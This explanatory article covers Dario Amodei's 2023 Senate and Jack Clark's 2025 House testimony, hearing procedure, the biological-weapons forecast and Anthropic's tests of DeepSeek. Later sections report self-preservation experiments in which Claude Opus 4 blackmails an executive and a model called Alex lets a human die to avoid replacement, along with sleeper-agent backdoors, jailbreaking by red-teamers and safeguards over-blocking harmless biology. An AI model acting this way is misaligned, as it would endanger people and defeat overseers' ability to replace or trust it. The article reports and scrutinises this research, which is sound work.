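# Dario Amodei's and Jack Clark's testimony to the US Congress

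## The two hearings and their setting

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark are co-founders of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI assistant Claude. Amodei, its chief executive, testified to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on July 25, 2023. Clark, then its head of policy, testified on June 25, 2025 to a House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Writers on AI policy often cite both appearances because in each, a founder of a leading AI company told lawmakers how the kind of technology it sells could do great harm.

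Both men came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where Amodei worked on research and Clark ran policy. They founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. The company builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and researches how to make them safe. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Clark had become its head of public benefit by September 2026, according to Inskeep and Al-Waheidi's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), a report for NPR.

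### How a hearing works

At a congressional hearing, members of a committee listen to statements from witnesses and question them. Committee staff look for suitable witnesses and often interview them before inviting them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, usually sends each witness a formal letter of invitation. Members of the two parties typically agree on the witness list, and a Senate rule entitles the minority to call its own witnesses for at least one day. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite only people who share one view. They can subpoena a reluctant witness, but most people come willingly because a hearing is a chance to publicize their opinions.

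Each witness gives two versions of the testimony. The written statement, due at least a day ahead in the Senate, contains the evidence and detailed proposals, and most committees let it be any length. At the hearing, the witness gives only a short summary, usually about five minutes long. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, for example, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2026) published "the five minute talk" he had given to a Senate subcommittee and linked separately to his full written testimony. A quotation from "the testimony" may therefore come from either text, and the two can differ a good deal. Amodei told the senators that his written statement covered three categories of risk and that he would spend his speaking time on one.

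Some witnesses also take an oath. Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* records one House committee asking witnesses to raise their right hands and swear to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". A sworn witness who knowingly lies about something material risks prosecution for perjury. Most Senate committees rarely require an oath at hearings about legislation, according to the research service's companion guide, also called *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Amodei still took one. In the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the chair swears in all three witnesses "in accordance with the custom of our Committee". The transcript of Clark's hearing, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows no oath between the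 chair's introduction of the witnesses and the first statement. The difference matters little, because an oath binds a witness to be honest about what he knows and believes, and much of what the two men offered was forecast and advice, which can be sincere and still turn out wrong.

Members then question the panel in turn. House rules give each member five minutes, and the chair of the July 2023 Senate hearing announced seven-minute rounds. Members can also submit questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing after the hearing. Representative Seth Moulton used them to ask which international norms on the military use of AI should be non-negotiable, and Clark sent his answers on September 10, 2025, eleven weeks after he testified (Clark 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

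A hearing gives members of Congress information and a public record that they can use when they draft a bill or argue for one, but it does not change the law. Changing the law requires both chambers to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The Senate Judiciary Committee can amend bills and send them to the full Senate. The House select committee can only investigate and recommend, because the 2023 resolution that created it gives it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution". Its members may introduce bills, but other committees handle those bills.

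### July 2023: oversight

ChatGPT had been public for less than eight months when Amodei testified, and Congress was still learning about the technology. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counts his hearing as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. It was the second in a series that the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law had begun on May 16. The first had made news because Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, testified with him. The chair opened that session with a recording of what sounded like his own voice reading words that ChatGPT had written.

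That chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. The ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, was Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. The two worked closely together, and a few weeks earlier they had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields social media platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal had come to favor a new regulatory agency, and he thought both parties might accept rules such as independent testing and licenses for companies doing high-risk development. Hawley was more concerned with the companies' power. His nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He said the Senate had talked about the large technology firms for years without passing anything, and he asked whether it would act this time.

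On July 21, four days before the hearing, President Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to let inside and outside experts test their models before release, to share information about risks, to guard unreleased models against theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks. The testing includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave badly or help with something harmful. Blumenthal praised the commitments but also called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He presented the hearing as a way to supply what they lacked. Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation* (2023), a law firm's summary for clients, likewise contrasts the voluntary promises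 with the specific, enforceable duties that Blumenthal wanted.

Anthropic launched Claude 2, the latest version of its model, for US users the month Amodei testified. Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), a preview from the morning of the hearing, described a company "known for being slow and careful" that had taken longer than OpenAI and others to release products. It also noted that AI companies say they want regulation while "continuing to move at breakneck speed". Amodei spoke both as someone who had studied the dangers closely and as the head of a company that would have to follow any rules he recommended.

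Two academics sat beside him. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila, is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked for a decade on how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio asked for licensing and much more safety research, including research on defenses against AI systems that escape control. Russell wanted a regulator able to order unsafe systems off the market. All three witnesses were uneasy about what speakers at the hearing called "open source" AI, or more exactly, open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models, so the maker can no longer restrict how people use them.

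No one on the panel thought the fears were exaggerated. Blumenthal said that the written statements had, "in a way", reinforced the nightmares he was hearing about from constituents, and he meant it as a compliment to the witnesses. Their agreement is some evidence for their view, since Bengio and Russell had no AI company of their own to protect. However, a committee already determined to regulate had chosen to invite all three witnesses.

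### June 2025: a race with China

By the time Clark testified, Donald Trump was president, Republicans controlled both chambers, and much of Washington's discussion of AI had turned to China. John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan, chaired the select committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, was its ranking member.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did much to bring about that turn. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time on many tests, and it reported that the model underlying R1 had cost strikingly little to train. Investors were alarmed, and on January 27 the American chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. R1 also reopened an argument about export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking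 machines abroad, here mainly to China. Some people took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, while others, including Anthropic, wanted to tighten them.

The select committee belonged firmly to the second camp. It had investigated DeepSeek earlier in the year, and Moolenaar told the hearing that the company had built on "distilled U.S. models", meaning it had trained its own system on the outputs of American ones. He was promoting a bill to require location checks on advanced chips. On the day of the hearing, he and Krishnamoorthi introduced another bill, to keep Chinese and Russian AI models out of the federal government.

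In May the House had passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate had not yet voted on its version when Clark testified. There was no general federal law on AI safety, so the moratorium threatened to block the only binding rules then in prospect.

Then, at the start of June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration had set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, to test advanced models. CAISI continued to test models, but with an emphasis on national security and foreign systems. Companies take part by choice. In a disclosure form for the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), Anthropic described its own arrangement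 as a "voluntary" agreement for pre-deployment testing, with no payment involved.

Clark testified alongside two defense specialists. Thomas Mahnken, president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank, described the rivalry with China as a long contest between two political systems. He thought the United States could lose it by carelessly letting China take its inventions, or by slowing down out of fear. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He argued that there were two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another, "humanity against time", toward AI that people might be unable to control. If such systems looked imminent, he said, Washington should consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing about the danger. Clark spoke about what he called "powerful AI", systems far beyond those of 2025.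 He asked members to picture it as a country of geniuses in a datacenter, a phrase from the opening of his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025).

The titles of the two hearings show a shift from overseeing AI companies to maintaining US leadership in AI. Senators met in 2023 for "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", and House members met in 2025 for "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) advertised the second hearing as being about an "AI arms race". Moolenaar spoke of a new Cold War and "the space race of the 21st century", a view in which a company like Anthropic was a national asset.

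Some of the contrast comes from the choice of committee, since a body that exists to study competition with China was likely to present its hearing as a contest with China. The discussions also overlapped more than the hearings' titles suggest. Amodei had put a secure chip supply chain first among his recommendations in 2023. In his opening statement in 2025, Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which people fight an army of machines, and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe". *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called the 2025 hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas.

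### Other appearances by Anthropic staff

*The Literature Grad Who Helped Build the Future*, YesPress' profile of Clark, mentions two earlier appearances before Congress from his years at OpenAI. On December 2, 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important thing the United States could control in its AI competition with China. He made this point at length in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Amodei himself to request testimony on December 17 about a Chinese cyberespionage campaign that had exploited Claude. Its public announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), asked only for "representatives" of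 each company. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that red-teams its frontier models, went instead and is on the witness list for *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025).

Neither Amodei nor Clark appears to have testified in 2026. In August, after hacking incidents involving autonomous AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to have the heads of the largest AI companies testify (MLex, *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say*, 2026). As members of the minority party, they could not convene a hearing or issue a subpoena themselves (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). Amodei has continued to lobby Congress in other ways. In February he was due to meet privately with Republicans from the Senate Banking Committee (Rabello, *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate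 Banking GOP on Tuesday*, 2026). He later published a letter again asking for federal rules on all frontier AI companies. The letter met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

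## Amodei in the Senate, 2023: the warning about biological weapons

Amodei told the senators that within two or three years, AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) gives a fuller version of the argument. It begins with the speed of AI progress, which he thought was the most important thing for lawmakers to understand.

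### From faster training to biological weapons

Amodei wrote that an AI system's power is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. He did not multiply these rates together. Doubling every two years means growing about 1.4 times a year, so the combined growth is between about 6 times a year (2 × 1.4 × 2) and 20 times a year (5 × 2 × 2). Over two years, that is 32 to 400 times.

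The product measures effective training effort. A 32-fold increase lets a company train a model as if it had 32 times the computing power, but it does not make the model 32 times as clever. Nor does the figure show when a model will gain a particular skill. Amodei had grounds for expecting ability to improve as well, because at OpenAI in 2018 he had been one of the first researchers to document smooth, rapid improvement of this kind, and he had seen it continue since. He called progress "predictable", though a range from 32 to 400 leaves much uncertainty. He advised writing policy for the technology that would exist two or three years later.

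He then grouped the risks by when they would arrive. Short-term risks were already present or imminent, and included bias, loss of privacy, copyright problems and misinformation. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering that people could use them to cause large-scale destruction. Long-term risks would come from increasingly autonomous systems and, at the extreme, included a threat to humanity as a whole.

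Amodei wanted the subcommittee to concentrate on the medium-term risks. The short-term risks were in the news every day, and Congress was already considering proposals about them. He thought the long-term risks "at least potentially real" and had signed a public statement about them, as had Bengio and Russell. But he found them too abstract and distant to address directly through policy, and suggested working first on nearer risks that could "serve as practice for them". The medium-term risks were close and severe. He named cybersecurity, nuclear technology and chemistry among them, but biology worried him most. Biology was also an easier subject for a Senate hearing, because senators who find machine takeover far-fetched can still worry about a man-made epidemic.

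In his written statement, Amodei gave three reasons for building the technology despite its dangers. First, the benefits would be profound if people could contain the risks. Second, giving up AI in the United States would hand its power to adversaries. Third, the best defenses against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them and to warn others. The second reason depends on how close the adversaries are. Russell, who had been in China a month earlier, told the same hearing that Americans had "slightly overstated" the current threat from there, because Chinese developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. Any AI company could give the third reason, and each one that acts on it adds to the speed of development that Amodei was warning about.

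### The biosecurity study

Amodei's main evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts, whom he called "world-class" but did not name. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialized knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The researchers found that the AI models of the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extended the trend by two to three years and saw "a substantial risk" that AI would by then fill in all the missing pieces.

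Anthropic published a little more detail the day after the hearing, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The experts had spent more than 150 hours with a version of the model without the public product's monitoring, and had learned to "jailbreak" it, or get around its refusals. In most areas the model seldom produced detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert's level, but in some it did so frequently. Larger models seemed more capable, which gave the extrapolation some support. Anthropic judged that the effect on a bad actor's chances was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It also reported that changing the training and filtering the output made harmful information harder to extract.

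Outsiders could not check these findings. Amodei described them "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. He said that the officials already briefed had all found the results "disquieting". Anthropic had good reason for secrecy, since a full account might help an attacker, but its post mentions quantitative tests without giving any scores. Others shared Amodei's concern. He pointed out that Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, had raised similar worries with the Senate in March. In December, the executive chair of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific told a Senate forum that the firm had been testing models for their developers since February (Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*).

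The study also seems to have lacked a comparison. Anthropic thought that a model could speed up an attacker "relative to solely having internet access", but showing this takes a control group that has only the internet, because a model may recite alarming facts that an attacker could have found in a library. Anthropic's post lists a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, from Amodei's former company OpenAI, later argued that the risk should be measured as improvement over existing resources.

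Amodei's written forecast was more careful than his spoken one. He wrote that AI would fill in the missing pieces "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", and that this could widen the range of people with the technical capability for an attack. That forecast can be right even if no attack ever happens. In his opening statement, he dropped the condition and spoke of "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

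### What the senators asked

Hawley used his first round to ask who owned Anthropic. Amodei confirmed that Google was an investor. He could not remember the size of its stake but accepted the figures Hawley cited from the press, $300 million for at least 10 percent. He said Google had no board seats and the relationship was mainly about hardware, because Anthropic needed computing power and the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud services. Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said this was "not occurring at the present time" and that he could not speak to the future.

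Amodei explained that Anthropic trains Claude on written principles, including one against misinformation. Hawley asked whether the company also told the model not to help massive companies make a profit, and said that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. Amodei answered with more about the training method. This did not really address Hawley's point, because a company can make a model follow its principles faithfully and still choose principles that suit its investors.

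Hawley returned to the subject of control, asking what would happen to AI production if China invaded Taiwan. Amodei said that a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan at some stage, and called the island a "hot spot". He was more struck by the timing, because he thought new chip factories in the United States might take five to seven years, while some of the "very scary applications" were two to three years away. He had little to say about whether to restrict Chinese components, and said he worried more about where American products ended up.

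Hawley also brought up that day's *Wall Street Journal* report on contractors in Kenya, who had earned an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Amodei said that Anthropic's method, in which one copy of a model helps to train another, reduced the need for such work. He believed that about three quarters of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the United States and Canada, and that all earned more than California's minimum wage.

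Blumenthal asked whether the law should require a way to shut down or recall a dangerous system, and Amodei agreed that it should. He said it would be best for tests to catch the danger before release, but the science of testing was so young that a system would "at least once, and unfortunately, perhaps repeatedly" pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe. Blumenthal also noted that an AI company that discovered an alarming failure had no duty to tell anyone, whereas aviation has a system for reporting accidents and incidents. All three witnesses supported a reporting requirement, and Amodei saw no important trade-off with innovation.

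Near the end, Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do first. Amodei chose mandatory testing. For the biological risks, he said he would "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". He said "we're going to have a really bad time" if restraints weren't in place by then.

### Open-weight models and loss of control

Safeguards like those Anthropic had built depend on a company's ability to monitor how people use its model, change the model's behavior and cut off users. Amodei said that with an open-weight model, all of that is "entirely out of your hands".

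Amodei did not ask for a general ban on open-source models. He thought that open source was good for most of science, that small and medium-sized models had benefits that might outweigh their risks, and that even the largest open models so far posed "relatively limited" danger. But he warned that if open models kept growing, they too would reach the level he feared in biology. He wanted their advocates to show how a developer could release a model so that users could not easily remove its guardrails. He also thought "open source" was a misleading name when the developer was a corporation spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Blumenthal had just criticized Meta for its Llama models, which fit that description. Anthropic kept its own weights private, so a limit on open release would have affected it little.

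Bengio went further and suggested that governments could stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models. Russell compared a company that publishes a dangerous model to one that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets. He said some of the liability should stay with the seller.

The two professors were more concerned than Amodei about harm from AI that no one was deliberately misusing. Russell described the "King Midas problem", in which a system pursues exactly the objective its designers gave it, but that objective is wrong. His example was social media algorithms, which were trained to maximize clicks and learned to manipulate people. He said the designers of language models do not even know what the models' objectives are. He preferred mathematical guarantees of safety to a developer's best efforts, and wanted computers to run only programs they could verify as safe.

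Bengio had shortened his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to "a few years or decades". He calculated that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely. Because regulation would not remove the risk, he wanted nonprofit laboratories in several democracies to work on defenses. Amodei did not dispute the danger, but differed from Bengio mainly on what Congress could usefully act on first. He told Blumenthal that truly autonomous models were further off than the biological risks, but perhaps not "a whole lot more".

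### How people received the testimony

The senators who spoke accepted the warning. Blumenthal repeated the two-year timeline in his opening remarks, and nobody on the subcommittee challenged the biological claim or asked to see the evidence in public. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was more skeptical of Anthropic's assurances about ethical use, and told Amodei that social media companies had not intended to harm children either. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, the summary Blumenthal's office released the next day, put election security first.

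BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported Amodei's weapons warning and his phrase "alarming combination of imminence and severity". Axios had noted that morning that the *New York Times* had called his company the "White-Hot Center of AI Doomerism". Advocates of AI safety were pleased, though more by the talk of extinction than by the biology. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended witnesses and members for a "substantive discussion of existential risks". *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about such risks write, describes expecting only a handful of relevant quotations and being surprised to find so many.

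The main doubt about the biological claim was whether a general chatbot would be much help to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic said in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it could see why people might be skeptical of giving biology priority. Making a weapon takes materials and practical skill as well as information, and the 2023 study had tested only information.

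### How the forecast has held up

Two to three years after the hearing is July 2025 to July 2026, so the forecast can now be judged. That requires separate evidence on what information models can provide and on what a novice can do with their help.

The first controlled studies found that language models had little effect. RAND (2024) had teams posing as attackers plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI gave research tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With access to GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies tested models from around the time of the hearing, when Anthropic itself thought the effect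 was small, so they provide little evidence about the models of 2025.

Over the next year the models improved. In a small trial described in Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, a post from March 2025, novices with the latest Claude made somewhat better plans for biological weapons than novices without it, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. These were a precaution. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give substantial help with such weapons, but had not determined that it would (Anthropic's *System card* (2025)).

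Anthropic's judgments became firmer in 2026. It now uses a threshold called CB-1 for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed it, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The CB-2 judgment is less certain. In *Claude Fable 5*, the card for an earlier pair of models, the company called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than before. Anthropic's assessments of its own products rely heavily on expert judgment. An outside critique, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, lists "dependence on human-intensive evaluations" among its points.

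The best evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial that began in June 2025, about two years after Amodei testified. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

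| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with AI got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

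This counts against the idea that a 2025 chatbot could turn a novice into a capable virologist, but it does not show that the help was worthless. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The novices may also have been bad at getting good answers from the models. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those they tested. Anthropic's own small laboratory study, reported in September 2025, also found no evidence that AI helped, although Anthropic noted that even the internet-only group did "surprisingly well".

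If Anthropic's assessments are correct, Amodei was therefore roughly right about what models would know. The evidence does not yet support his spoken claim that many more people would be able to carry out attacks. The absence of an attack would not prove that claim wrong, because Anthropic and others added safeguards, as he had asked in his written forecast.

Those safeguards had been stopping too much harmless scientific work, so in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent. It kept the blocks on areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The following month the company disclosed that it had blocked several attempts at research that could have supported biological weapons. The users were scientists, whereas Amodei had warned about novices. *Anthropic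 says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one user who wanted help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic could not determine whether the research in these cases was legitimate, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026).

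## Clark in the House, 2025: the race with China and the need for safety

Clark told the select committee that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would be "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because the country also had to make the technology safe. In an interview for Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), published the morning he testified, he said America would also have "a whole pile of other work" to do.

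Clark wanted the United States to win the race because he believed AI systems reflect the societies that build them. He said AI from democracies would be better for all of humanity, while AI from authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever the people building it wanted.

Clark had some evidence for the second half of this claim. He reported that Anthropic had an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 act as an online content moderator, with few instructions about what to allow. Its decisions consistently matched the Chinese Communist Party's known restrictions. R1 also gave harsher ratings to posts criticizing human rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. This looks more like a general bias toward governments than a bias toward Beijing alone. But Clark gave no figures, and no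 results for Claude in the same role. One company's models can't show that the problem is inescapable, especially when anyone can download R1 and retrain it.

Clark argued that winning the race with China would not be enough, because powerful AI creates risks of misuse and accidents whoever builds it. Misuse means people using a system to do harm. A model that gets better at science also gets better at its dangerous parts, though Clark said careful testing and controls could reduce this risk. Accidents happen when a system does something its makers never intended. He illustrated misuse mainly with a Chinese model and accidents with one from his own company.

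### Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek

Anthropic evaluated DeepSeek's original R1, from January 2025, and the late May update, R1-0528, with some of the national security tests it uses on Claude. Clark concluded that each model was about six months behind the US frontier when it was released.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up in training another AI model | 0.4% | 8.5% | Sonnet 3.6: 26.25%; Opus 4: 200% |
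| Score on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, out of 100 | about 17 | about 22 | Sonnet 3.7: about 50; Sonnet 4: over 80 |
| Refusals on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons | not given | 4 | 13 and 12, for two Claude 4 models |

"Six months" summarizes very uneven results. The updated R1 came closest in hacking, where it succeeded about 20 percent less often than Claude Sonnet 4 on ten difficult challenges that involved finding and exploiting software flaws. It did much worse than a Claude model from October 2024 at speeding up the training of another model. An experienced human engineer scored 400 percent on that test, twice Claude Opus 4's score.

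R1 did beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one evaluation of biological weapons knowledge, where the R1 and Claude models all beat human experts. Clark covered this in one sentence, calling it "an interesting exception". But he also wrote that if a model outscored frontier American models on these evaluations, its capabilities would deserve national security consideration. One subset of one evaluation may not mean much, but by his own standard he should have discussed the result further.

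The refusal counts show that R1 was less guarded than Claude. Twenty-four questions is a small set, but a gap of eight or nine is unlikely to be due to chance. The counts are weaker evidence that R1 was more dangerous, because the two Claude models still answered 11 and 12 of the questions, and Sonnet 4 scored more than three times as high as R1-0528 on the pathogen test. A person looking for help could have had answers to about half the questions from the stronger Claude models, or to five sixths of them from R1. Clark mentioned an "expected 50% refusal threshold" but did not explain who had set it or why half was enough. He also did not say whether the test included the stricter safeguards that Anthropic had added to Opus 4 in May.

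Clark's written answers in September were more measured. He wrote that R1 had no capabilities "that would create materially new national security risks", although it often complied with harmful requests. He also said that the original R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. The six-month figure had sounded reassuring in June, but it meant that the lead had shrunk by a year. In one question, Representative Haley Stevens assumed that models like Claude "consistently refuse" requests about biological weapons. Clark repeated the counts of 13 and 12 out of 24 but did not point out that they contradicted her.

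Krishnamoorthi described a simpler test at the hearing, in which his staff had asked Claude and DeepSeek's model for a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia as a healthy choice. Claude declined, and DeepSeek's model wrote one. Clark agreed that this was unacceptable and said that DeepSeek tested its models for conformity with party doctrine but did no other safety work. R1's four refusals in Anthropic's own test suggest that he overstated this, unless R1 had learned to refuse from the outputs of American models.

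This was one company's account of a competitor, given to a committee that was considering further restrictions on that competitor's access to chips. Clark cited no published report that outsiders could check. His reason for keeping the tests private was that developers can train their models to do well on public ones. The updated R1 had looked close to the frontier on some public tests, but by Anthropic's measurements it was not. To his credit, Clark included results that were unfavorable to Claude. He also acknowledged that Anthropic knew less about national security than the government did, which was one reason he wanted CAISI to run such tests itself.

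### The blackmail test

As his example of an accident, Clark described an experiment with Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions of the scenario, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept it running. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly when tested.

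Clark acknowledged that the researchers had built "an extreme experimental situation" and that no one had yet seen such behavior in the real world. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often a deployed model would blackmail someone. But it shows that a model trained to be helpful and harmless may still behave very differently under pressure, and the results from other companies make it harder to attribute the behavior to a quirk of Claude.

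Clark then said the test was an example of a kind of risk that "we can manage" at home, "but we can't manage this in China".

Neither part of Clark's claim follows from the experiment. Anthropic had found the blackmail behavior, but Clark didn't tell the members how to fix it, and no federal law required American companies to look for such behavior or publish what they found. Americans could also look for blackmail in the Chinese model R1, because its weights were open, and Anthropic had just tested two versions of it. Clark's point is stronger for models that Chinese companies have not released, and for whether those companies would be willing to fix problems that others find.

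Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, had read about the blackmail in Clark's newsletter. He was bothered that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data, and he asked whether he should be worried. Clark said he shouldn't, because AI companies research this behavior and publish what they find, increasingly in partnership with the government. He said members would hear about such behavior in American models but not in Chinese ones.

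Dunn asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said yes. Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents" had shown that a developer can train a model to seem fine until a trigger word or phrase appears, and then do something harmful, such as write insecure code. Clark said checking a single model for this would take one of Anthropic's teams about a month. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt much better.

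Dunn had good reason to say so, because a hidden trigger would be just as hard to find in an American model. Clark wrote in his statement that the difficulty of testing for such risks "underscores a need for trust in AI model developers". His reassurance therefore depended partly on the good faith of developers, including his own company, Anthropic.

Krishnamoorthi brought up an experiment that Anthropic had published the week before. Researchers had named a model Alex and told it that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it. Krishnamoorthi said that when the model had the chance to let Kyle die, it "chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human", and he asked Clark to confirm this. Clark answered that Anthropic puts its models in "edge-case scenarios" and that they sometimes do things the company then has to study. Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes or no, and Clark said, "Correct."

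No one at the hearing mentioned that Alex resisted replacement even when the new model would have had the same goals, a detail that a reader pointed out in a comment on thezvi's post about the hearing. A system trying to finish a job has a reason to stay switched on, but that reason disappears if its successor will do the same job. The commenter inferred that models may learn survival as a goal in itself during training. Another possible explanation is that the model was continuing a familiar kind of story about an AI under threat.

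### Safety, speed and the second race

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, asked what would happen when AI systems could do their own research and development. He understood that developers no longer write each rule a system follows, and that a system able to improve itself might solve problems in ways people couldn't control. He wanted to know how the United States could use this ability while keeping China from gaining it.

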